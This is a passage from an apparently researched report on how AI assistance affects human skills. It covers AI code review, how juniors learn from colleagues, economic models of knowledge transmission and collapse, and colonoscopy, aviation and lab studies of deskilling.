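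Reviewers normally rely partly on the author's track record and knowledge of that part of the software. Respondents relied on these less for AI-written changes and more on the expertise of whoever had instructed the AI. For AI-written code, 55% said that mentally working through the critical cases would be enough to convince them, compared with 29% for human-written code. Fewer accepted good test coverage as sufficient for AI-written code than for human-written code.

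This kind of review takes time, which the doubling of silent approvals at He and colleagues' company suggests reviewers didn't have. People also may not do what they say. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to some code. Telling them that an AI had written it made no clear difference, but making the code more complex led them to accept more of the incorrect revisions. If that carries over to real work, the growing size of pull requests may harm review more than misplaced trust in AI does.

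Reviewers' extra work includes some that the code's author used to do. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the missing reasons, tests and ownership that a reviewer has to make up for when someone submits generated code they haven't properly checked. Some open-source projects have started to return this work to contributors. In research that the paper cites, 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub had a policy on AI contributions. Most of these policies allowed AI, but 74% required a person to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of it.

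### The case for AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every change and comment within seconds, including at weekends and on the dull pull requests that colleagues put off. Human review also catches less than the word "review" suggests. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents have made human inspection obsolete. It cites research by Czerwonka and colleagues at Microsoft, which concluded that code reviews at the company did not find bugs, in the sense of deep logic errors. Some of the employees whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed complained about reviewers who commented on formatting and missed security problems.

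AI reviewers find real defects. In Zhong and colleagues' data, they suggested 88,011 specific code replacements, and projects adopted 16.6% of them. People suggested 25,673, of which projects adopted 56.5%, so each group contributed about 14,500 adopted suggestions. About 5,500 of the adopted AI suggestions dealt with defects, compared with 330 of those from people. The true gap in defects found is certainly smaller, because a person who spots a defect often just describes it and leaves the author to write the fix.

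Nobody adopted about 73,000 of the AI reviewers' suggestions. Zhong and colleagues examined a sample of 383 of these that had received a reply. The suggestion was wrong in 29% of cases, but in another 24% the code's author fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI reviewer had still pointed to something worth fixing. Adopted suggestions from AI reviewers also tended to make code slightly longer and more complex, while those from people made it slightly simpler. These conversations date from November 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since, so current AI reviewers probably waste less of people's time.

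The adopted suggestions show that AI reviewers caught defects the code's authors had missed, but a colleague might also have caught them. None of these studies had people and AI review the same changes separately, so we don't know how far their errors overlap, which determines what a second reader adds. There is some reason for concern about overlap when agents both write and review the code. In 94% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started by commenting on agent-written code, the same agent had written the code.

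For a company that can't review everything, an AI reviewer is better than none. It can also take over the comments on style and simple logic that made up much of human review in Bacchelli and Bird's sample, which would leave colleagues more time to ask what a change is for. But an AI review doesn't teach a second person on the team how the code works. At He and colleagues' company, nearly a third of changes now go into the software without any recorded human review. If the developer who submitted one of these changes also accepted the AI agent's code without reading it, there may be nobody at the company who understands it.

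## How juniors learn from colleagues, and what AI changes

A colleague who explains a correction is also teaching. Suppose a junior analyst on the ministry's funding team watches a senior colleague check a pupil forecast and notices that he reads the list of councils before he looks at any totals. A month later she checks a forecast herself and misses a council that is about to merge. He points out the mistake and tells her what went wrong the last time two councils merged.

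Watching him showed her what an expert looks at, but not why. Trying it herself showed her what she couldn't yet do. His correction fixed this forecast, and the reason he gave may also help her notice out-of-date files that have nothing to do with councils. She could have read a rule about mergers in a manual, but no manual lists every way a file can be out of date.

Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who thought that apprentices who watch and copy a master pick up rules that even the master doesn't know he follows. People can also acquire such tacit knowledge alone, by trial and error, but Ide considers this an inefficient substitute for a mentor.

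AI can interrupt the process at several points. If the junior analyst asks a model to check the forecast, she doesn't try to do it herself, and her colleague sees no mistake to correct. But a model can also explain a correction as many times as she likes.

### What juniors gain from sitting near colleagues

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised 2026) measured how much feedback software engineers gave each other at a large American online retailer. Colleagues had to review every change to important code before it went live. Some teams sat in one building, while others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart.

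Before the pandemic, engineers on teams that sat together received 23.9% more review comments than engineers on split teams. Most of this gap disappeared when the offices closed. Emanuel and colleagues compared the two kinds of team before and after the closure, and estimate that sitting together increased feedback by 18.3%, or about 1.5 comments per code change. Comments from people outside the team showed no such pattern, which makes it less likely that the teams sitting together simply had projects that needed more feedback.

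About half of the effect came from follow-up exchanges, in which the code's author asked a question and the reviewer replied. Juniors often learn the reason for a correction this way. The comments engineers lost when they were apart were disproportionately the useful ones, according to an algorithm the researchers trained on other engineers' ratings.

Working a ten-minute walk from teammates reduced feedback as much as working several states away. Having even one distant teammate also reduced feedback between people who still sat together, apparently because the whole team moved its meetings online. Small changes in how easily colleagues can talk may therefore have large effects on what they learn. The study doesn't test whether AI has a similar effect. One difference is that an engineer who asks a model instead of her colleagues still gets an answer, while most of the engineers sent home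 in 2020 had no such substitute.

Newer and younger engineers lost the most feedback when the offices closed, while those who were neither new nor young lost no detectable amount. Women lost more than men and asked fewer people for feedback once they had to ask remotely. If asking remotely discourages some people, a private chatbot might help them get answers but leave them with even less contact with colleagues.

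There is also some evidence that engineers learned from the feedback. After the company asked staff to come in three days a week, engineers whose teammates worked in the same office became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a bug so serious that someone had to undo the code change immediately. That is a large improvement, since only 3.5% of changes had such bugs. Newer and younger engineers improved about twice as much as the average engineer.

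However, the data on comments end in December 2020, and the data on quality begin that month, so Emanuel and colleagues couldn't check whether engineers who received helpful comments later wrote better code. Working in an office also changes more than the comments people receive. The best evidence of learning is that engineers who had spent more time on teams that sat together still wrote better code when everyone worked remotely.

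Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, so a company that judged them by this quarter's output would count their teaching as a loss. AI could make that loss look larger. If a senior engineer can produce twice as much in an hour with AI, the company loses twice as much output as before for every hour she spends teaching a junior.

### When the expert no longer needs the trainee

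Experts teach partly because they need help. In open surgery, a senior surgeon can't do most of the work without another pair of hands in the patient, so residents (trainee surgeons) learn by helping. Surgical robots removed this need by letting the surgeon control four robotic arms alone from a console about 15 feet from the patient.

*Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (Beane, 2018) describes two years of research on how residents coped. Beane watched hundreds of robotic and traditional operations at five American hospitals and interviewed surgeons and residents at 13 more. During robotic operations, residents stood at the bedside clearing smoke and fluids, or sat at a second console and waited for a turn. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), Beane said residents got "ten to twenty times less practice".

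The practice residents did get in robotic surgery was also worse. A surgeon who saw a resident make a mistake could take over the controls completely, which one resident compared to sitting in the corner in a dunce's cap. In open surgery, a resident whose technique needed correcting kept working. Robotic surgery residents therefore watched a lot and received a lot of criticism, but had few chances to try again.

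Beane's paper *Shadow Learning* (2018) describes how a minority of residents became competent anyway, by learning out of sight and in ways that broke the profession's norms. Some residents specialised in robotic surgery early and neglected their general training. Others rehearsed on simulators and watched recorded operations, and many operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Senior surgeons then gave more console time to the residents who could already operate well, which left even less for the others.

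All the residents could legally perform robotic surgery when they finished training, whether or not they had learned how. Organisations that choose people to oversee AI by job title or years of service could have the same problem, because a senior analyst in 2032 may have ten years' experience of a job in which an AI agent did most of the analysis.

Beane's evidence comes from observation and interviews, so it is stronger on how residents lost practice than on how much worse they operated as a result. The robot was not an AI system, since a surgeon controlled every movement, but like AI, it made the trainee optional. An analyst who once needed a junior to clean a dataset can now give the job to an AI agent, and including the junior takes extra time. In an article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, Beane writes that he and his colleagues have seen intelligent machines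 in many companies move trainees away from chances to learn.

Unlike a surgical resident, who can't operate on patients alone for practice, a junior analyst can practice finding errors on her own. She can check last year's forecast without AI and compare her findings with the errors that colleagues originally found, provided someone gives her time to do it.

### Learning a new skill with AI

Shen and Tamkin's experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of never-skilling in an office job. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used its Trio library. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program runs other tasks while it waits for one to finish.

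The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Shen and Tamkin gave some of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

Engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

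The engineers without AI made more errors, including misunderstandings of Trio, and had no colleague to correct them. When they misunderstood something, the program failed and they had to work out why on their own. Anthropic, which published a summary of the experiment, suggests that this is how they became better at debugging.

Scores varied widely among the AI users. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their screens and sorted them by how they had used the assistant:

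| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
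| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more able or more curious to begin with, and might have scored even higher without it. The results therefore don't show that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations. Some rows also contain so few people that one good or bad score would change the average considerably.

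The experiment compared people who had AI with people who had no help, so it doesn't show what juniors lose when they ask a model instead of a colleague. A colleague in a hurry might also write the code for a junior, who would then learn just as little. Anthropic lists the difference between AI and human help as an open question.

The quiz also came right after a short task. An engineer who scores 50% on her first day with a library may know it well after a month, with or without AI. Never-skilling would mean she still couldn't find the errors after a year or two of work, and no experiment here followed people for that long. Shen and Tamkin's results make never-skilling more plausible, but they don't show how common it is.

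### Why debugging matters for oversight

Juniors can do without some of the skills that AI now supplies. Anthropic expects remembering a programming language's exact syntax to matter less as AI writes more code, and an engineer who has to look up a command can still recognise a bad design.

Debugging is different because overseeing AI depends on it. Someone who supervises a coding agent has to notice that code is wrong and work out why, often when it looks fine and passes its tests. An asynchronous program might work until two tasks finish in an unusual order, and a reviewer will test for this only if she can imagine it going wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with silent defects, some programmers produced output that exposed the defect and still didn't recognise it.

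People seem to learn to catch mistakes largely by fixing their own. An engineer who has spent an afternoon finding out why two tasks interfered with each other will probably check for that problem the next time she reads similar code. A good AI assistant prevents the mistake or fixes it in seconds, which spares her the frustration but may also keep her from learning the lesson. She then has to catch the assistant's rarer and subtler mistakes with less practice than her predecessors had on ordinary ones.

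The same reasoning applies outside programming. A junior analyst who has never built a forecast that turned out wrong has little reason to distrust one that looks right. But some struggles teach very little, such as spending an afternoon looking for a missing comma. If AI mainly saves juniors from problems like that, they have more time for problems they can learn from.

### Evidence that AI can help people learn

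Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those with earlier access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those without, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

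By contrast, in another set of trials with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved people's performance while they had it but made them do about 0.42 standard deviations worse afterwards without it. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

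These trials fit Shen and Tamkin's results better than their averages suggest. In most of them, people who asked AI to explain things did well later, and people who asked it to do the work did badly. The same caution applies, because participants chose how to use the AI. A junior's choice may also depend on her workload. Shen and Tamkin encouraged participants to work as quickly as possible, and a manager who regularly praises fast delivery encourages juniors to do the same.

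The strongest evidence from a real workplace that AI can help novices comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during customer conversations. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports that productivity in the study rose by 14% on average and by 34% among the least experienced agents. The assistant appears to have spread the best agents' habits to novices, who would otherwise have had to learn them from colleagues over months.

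This seriously challenges the idea that tacit knowledge only passes between people. If a system can learn how experts calm an angry customer and suggest the same approach at the right moment, at least some of that know-how was easier to write down than it seemed. But the productivity figures are for agents who had the assistant at hand, so they don't by themselves show whether a novice who accepts good suggestions many times a day learns to recognise a bad one. Support agents also find out quickly whether a reply worked, which analysts often don't.

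Some experienced staff are optimistic as well. The senior engineer in Anthropic's staff study who noticed fewer questions from juniors also thought that juniors now learned faster. This is one person's impression, but that person used to answer those questions. Developers interviewed for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) also said that AI tools helped them learn new technologies, though some were still uncomfortable applying what they had learned without the tools.

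### Ide's model of who learns from whom

AI could affect which jobs juniors get and whom they learn from, even if it doesn't stop them from learning on the job. Ide studies this with a mathematical model of an economy in which people work first as novices and then as experts.

Each expert needs several novices to do routine work. A novice who works for an expert absorbs that expert's tacit knowledge and becomes equally skilled in the next period. Novices therefore want to work for the best experts, but they have no savings to pay for the training. They can't borrow the money either, because a lender can't repossess know-how if they default. In exchange for the training, they instead accept low wages or, in practice, very long hours.

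Suppose a profession has ten experts and ten novices, and each expert who takes on work needs two novices. The five best experts hire all ten, and the other five don't produce anything. Every novice learns from someone in the top half, so the next generation is better than the last. Now suppose AI takes over some of the routine work and each expert needs only 1.25 novices on average, so it takes eight experts to employ all ten novices. Nearly four of the novices now work for experts ranked sixth to eighth. They learn less than they would have, and later they have less to teach.

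In Ide's model, average skill and output eventually grow in each period by a factor of

1 + g = n^θ

where *n* is the number of novices each working expert needs, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the very best experts stand above the rest. When automation lowers *n*, growth slows. In the values that Ide uses as an illustration, θ is 0.5 and *n* falls from 1.7 to 1.2, so growth falls from about 30% to about 10% per period.

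The losses take time to appear. With the same values, output immediately jumps by 68%, because machines do the automated tasks better and more experts can now afford to work. Output falls below what it would have been without automation only in the third period afterwards, or about 30 years later if a period lasts a decade. An employer who looked at just the first few years would see only gains. Ide chose these values to show how the model works, so they aren't a forecast.

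Experts automate too much in this model because novices can't pay them to do otherwise. A junior might be willing to give up a fifth of her future earnings to train with a top analyst, but she can only offer to do work that an AI now does better. The analyst therefore has little reason to take her on, even if the skill she would gain is worth more than the work the AI saves.

The crucial assumption is that an expert can supervise only a fixed amount of work. If AI also saves experts time, the best of them could run more projects at once and train more novices in total, so skill would spread faster. Ide shows that this can outweigh the loss of novices on each project if the AI is much more productive than novices and supervising the remaining novices doesn't use up the time saved. It isn't clear which effect is larger in practice. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss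 of places for novices better, but acknowledges that researchers don't yet know where displaced juniors go. Press reports suggest that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

The model also assumes that all routine work teaches equally well and that novices learn everything their mentor knows. An analyst who spends a week reformatting spreadsheets probably learns very little about forecasting, and in an extension of the model, Ide finds that automating tasks like this does not harm learning. An expert with fewer novices may also teach each of them better. Ide leaves to future work whether AI could itself teach tacit knowledge, as the assistant in the customer support study may have done.

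### Whether employers are hiring fewer juniors

Recent employment figures are consistent with a loss of entry-level jobs. Catrinescu cites American payroll data on workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. By June 2026, their employment was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations since November 2022. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

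Researchers disagree about why young people are struggling in the job market. The European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area mainly to a cooling economy, and the OECD thinks language models have played a limited role. Emanuel and colleagues attribute 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024 to remote work. In jobs that people can do from home, young graduates' prospects had begun to worsen before generative AI spread. According to Ide, a study in Denmark found that workers widely adopted chatbots, with little measurable effect on earnings.

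These explanations can both be true. The payroll data compare occupations by how exposed they are to AI, while the estimate for remote work covers all young graduates and stops in 2024. A company whose staff work from home may find it harder to train juniors and convenient to replace them with AI. An employer's reason for not hiring someone makes little difference to the supply of future experts. But if remote work is the main cause, restricting AI would bring back few of the lost jobs.

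### Shared knowledge and the risk of collapse

When the analyst works out why her pupil total is low, she may also tell her team about the outdated file, or write a note that helps someone she has never met. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a mathematical model of what happens when AI answers a person's question without producing these benefits for others.

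People in the model need two kinds of knowledge to make good decisions. General knowledge, such as how school funding works, is common to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as why this council's total is low, concerns the case at hand. Effort produces some of both, but people choose how much effort to make based only on how it benefits them. Each person adds too little to general knowledge to notice any benefit from her contribution.

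An accurate AI tells people about their own case, so they make less effort. At first they are better off. But the group also adds less to its general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes. The model describes this with the equation

1/X′ = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

where *X* is how precise the group's general knowledge is now and *X′* is how precise it will be in the next period. *E* is everyone's combined effort, λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how quickly the world changes. Suppose *X* is 20 and Σ² is 0.01. If nobody makes any effort, *X* falls to about 16.7 by the next period. To keep it at 20, people's effort has to add 5.

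Whether knowledge keeps falling depends on how much people cut their effort when the benefit of making slightly more effort shrinks. Economists call this responsiveness the elasticity of effort. If the elasticity is 4, a 1% fall in that benefit reduces effort by about 4%.

An elasticity of 4 is the threshold in the model. When general knowledge is already low and then halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to about a quarter. The benefit of effort also falls, by about 29%, because people understand less of what they find out about their own case. With an elasticity of exactly 4, people's effort would also fall to a quarter, just enough to maintain general knowledge at its new level. With a higher elasticity, effort would fall further, and general knowledge would shrink until none was left. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse.

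Above the threshold, a group that starts with plenty of general knowledge can keep it if the AI isn't too accurate. Past a certain accuracy, general knowledge collapses however much the group started with. Below the threshold, a group with little general knowledge recovers some of it. More accurate AI still leaves the group with less than it would otherwise have had, and beyond some level of accuracy people are worse off overall.

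Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured this elasticity, although the result depends on it. It probably differs between jobs. Doctors must complete years of training however good their AI is, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such requirements make collapse less likely. An analyst with no such requirement might cut her effort much more.

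Kallel and El Louadi also object that people may use the effort they save to work on harder problems, which could add to general knowledge. The main version of the model leaves this out and assumes that AI produces no general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some, the worst outcome was no longer a complete loss of general knowledge, but better AI could still reduce what people knew. They also assume that advice about a particular case is worthless to someone without general knowledge, which is a strong assumption because people often follow good advice without understanding the subject.

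The best-known evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found about a quarter fewer questions on the site in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to places with restricted access to ChatGPT. According to Catrinescu, the site received only about 1,400 new questions a month by July 2026, down from over 200,000 at its peak in 2014. But the decline began before language models, and programmers may also be sharing some of the same knowledge in private chats and company documents, where researchers can't count it.

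In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, wider sharing of what people learn always helps, because each person's effort then benefits more people. They also consider deliberately making AI advice less accurate. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a temporary halt to agentic AI followed by a permanent limit on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible and prefer better ways to collect and check human knowledge.

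The model also has no equivalent of a senior colleague, because each generation makes its choices and is then replaced by an identical one. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that adding overlapping generations would change the conclusions about when knowledge collapses, since older people can pass on what they know. Ide's model does include older experts, and in it AI slows the spread of skill by sending novices to weaker experts. Older colleagues can protect a team's knowledge only while they still have it and younger colleagues still come to them for it.

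## Whether experienced staff lose skills they hand to AI

The senior analyst who remembers the last council merger built that knowledge by checking forecasts himself. If a model now does the checking and he only signs off the result, he gets less practice, and in a few years he may not notice an outdated file either. Because he already has the skill, unlike a junior, researchers can measure any decline by comparing how well he works without AI before and after a period of using it.

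Few workplaces keep records that show how well staff work without AI before and after they start using it, but colonoscopy clinics do. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for small growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The share of procedures in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of how well the doctor searches. AI tools help by marking possible polyps on the screen. Studies in Poland and Norway measured how much doctors found without AI after a period of using it, and only the Polish study found a decline.

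### Two studies of colonoscopy

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the tool was then on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the tool.

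The 19 doctors had 28 years' experience on average. They found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before the AI tool arrived and in 22.4% on days without AI afterwards. If the patients in both periods were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about one in five patients whose adenomas they would have found before.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found about as much after the AI was removed as they had before they got it. Mori worked on both studies.

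| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with over 2,000 colonoscopies | 6 experienced (over 1,000) and 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) |
| Procedures | 1,443 without AI | 5,013 across three phases |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size, or a cancer | A polyp of any type that looked at least 5 mm across |
| AI at the time of the test | Off that day but on for other days | Withdrawn |
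| Procedures with a find, before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
| Procedures with a find, without AI afterwards | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced 0.93 (0.76–1.12), inexperienced 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a find after AI use with the odds before it, so 1 means no change and a lower number means a decline.

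The two studies could both be right, partly because they counted different things. If AI use leads doctors to miss mainly the smallest growths, the Polish measure would show the loss and the Norwegian one wouldn't. The Polish data give this some support, since doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, after AI was introduced as before (0.063 per procedure against 0.062). But advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a drop of almost half.

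The studies also differed in their patients. About 13% of the Norwegian procedures were on people with inflammatory bowel disease, whom the Polish study excluded. Doctors found large polyps in these people only about half as often as in patients with symptoms.

Another difference is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A doctor who relied on the tool yesterday may still partly expect it to mark the screen today. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether.

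The amount of AI use also makes lost skill an unlikely explanation for the Polish result. The Polish analysis included 734 procedures with AI, about 39 per doctor, although the doctors also used the tool in some procedures that the analysis left out. In Norway, the experienced doctors used AI in about 180 procedures each. If missed practice were the cause, the Norwegian doctors should have declined more than the Polish ones. Doctors with decades of practice would also be unlikely to lose much ability in three months while still working without AI on many days. If AI did cause the Polish decline, it probably changed how hard the doctors looked or where they looked.

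The Norwegian study has its own weakness as a test of deskilling, because its experienced doctors may have largely ignored the AI and so kept practising their skills. They detected no more with it (26.7%) than they had without it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, finding large polyps in 39.5% of procedures with AI. They kept up their original rate afterwards, but by then they had about 17 months' more experience and might have improved further if they had never used AI.

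### Objections to the Polish study

Critics and the researchers themselves have raised several other explanations for the Polish decline:

- **Different patients.** The patients in the later period were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was over 60, but not for finer differences in age.
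- **More work.** Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España, pointed out that the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have been tired or hurried.
- **No record of time spent looking.** The study had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. It therefore can't show whether they hurried.
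- **A return to normal.** Detection fell by 8 and 12 points at the two clinics with the highest starting rates, but by only about 1 and 4 points at the other two. Clinics that had an unusually good autumn would probably have fallen back anyway.
- **Few doctors.** Some of the 19 performed only a handful of the procedures.
- **No comparison clinics.** Every clinic introduced AI, so a seasonal or general trend could look like an effect of the tool. Sánchez rates the result as an early signal for this kind of reason.

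Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that other measures did not decline significantly, which they find difficult to reconcile with real skill loss. But one of these measures, the average number of adenomas per procedure, fell by a fifth, about as much as the main measure. This weakens their objection, although the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

The results from days when the AI was on raise more doubt. On those days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, still below the 28.4% from before they had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8 percentage points. If the doctors had lost only some of their unaided skill, they should have done better on AI days than before they had the tool. Detection fell on both kinds of day, as it would have if a change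 in patients or workload were responsible.

The doctors might instead have become less attentive whether the tool was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that the earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit. Doctors in those trials worked both with and without AI, so using the tool may have made their unaided work worse, which would make the tool look better by comparison. If so, hospitals have been buying these tools based on evidence that overstates their benefit, but the Polish data alone aren't enough to show this.

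Replying to critics, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring signal. According to Pedersen and colleagues, doctors in that study maintained their detection rates when working without AI after it became available, and those with high detection rates improved faster. But the study ran for three years, so the doctors' growing experience could again have hidden a loss of skill.

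### How large a decline the Norwegian study could have missed

The Norwegian study found no significant change, but it could have missed a fairly large one. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio extends down to 0.76. They initially found a large polyp in 28.3% of procedures, and an odds ratio of 0.76 would lower that to 23.1%. This fall of about 5 percentage points would be nearly as large as the 6-point fall in Poland. The confidence intervals also include a fall from 31.9% to 27.0% for the inexperienced doctors and a fall of about 4 points for all 13 doctors together.

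These odds ratios adjust for which doctor performed each procedure but not for differences between patients. In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors had older patients and fewer patients with bowel disease. Both changes make polyps easier to find, which could have hidden a decline.

The two studies also conflict less than they appear to. If their measures are treated as comparable, the difference between the Polish result and the result for experienced Norwegian doctors has a p-value of about 0.07, so it could be due to chance. The experienced Norwegian doctors performed just over 1,000 procedures in each phase, but a study would need roughly 3,400 per phase to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%.

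Individual results varied widely. Three of the experienced doctors found more after using AI than before, and three found less. One doctor's rate fell from 36% to 29%, while another's rose from 14% to 28% on only 47 procedures. A clinic that tested a single doctor this way could easily mistake luck for a change in skill.

On balance, the Norwegian study is good evidence that months of AI use do not cause a large, lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens after ten years.

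### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner and colleagues (2014) examined how well pilots had kept the skills needed to fly manually. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, pilots' manual control stayed largely intact, but their thinking skills declined, including keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes the weakened skills as ones that pilots rarely practised, such as navigating and recalling procedures.

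The skills that declined in pilots are similar to the ones people need to oversee AI. An analyst who has left forecasting to a model for years may still write spreadsheet formulas as quickly as ever, but be slower to notice that a total is implausible or to work out why. A manager would not notice this decline by watching him type.

Analysts' skills might decline more than pilots' skills, because pilots have to meet rules on recent practice and most office workers don't. But an analyst who edits a model's draft may stay more involved in the task than a pilot who watches an autopilot.

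Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that automated part of their work. When the firm stopped using the software, it became clear that the accountants no longer fully understood how to do those tasks themselves. The researchers traced the problem to a cycle in which people relied on the software, paid less attention to what it did, and so came to depend on it more.

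This case resembles the ministry more than colonoscopy does, and it involves years of use instead of months. But it covers only one firm, and nobody tested the accountants before they got the software. Some may have joined later and never learned the work, so deskilling may not be the whole explanation.

### Experiments on unaided performance

Experiments that assign AI at random can separate its effect from changes in patients or workload. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the trials described earlier, which had 1,222 participants. In the first, 354 people recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half of them had an AI assistant that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any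 problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who had never had it. They also skipped 20% of them, against 11%. Two further trials found differences in the same direction:

| Trial | Solved without AI (AI group / others) | Skipped (AI group / others) | Correct among problems attempted (AI group / others) |
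|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The first trial exaggerates the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. If everyone they excluded would have failed all three final problems, both groups would have scored about 55%.

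The second trial fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 6 points, which is the better estimate for fractions, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

The last column of the table shows that people who had used AI did somewhat worse even on problems they attempted, so giving up explains only part of the gap. They may have been less able to solve the problems, or they may have tried less hard without pressing "skip".

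In the second trial, most participants who had the assistant used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The few who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had access. Neither of the last two groups had help, so the difference between them must reflect chance or the kind of person who chooses not to use AI. Comparisons between heavy and light users in a workplace would have the same problem.

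Other experiments show smaller effects or none. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve puzzles by putting six objects in order. For 20 minutes, some of them could accept a small penalty to have an AI reveal where one object belonged. When everyone later worked alone, accuracy was about the same in all groups, but people whose help had carried the lowest penalty took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had received no help. Trattner reports that Karny and colleagues found neither a lasting benefit nor a loss of skill in a decision-making task.

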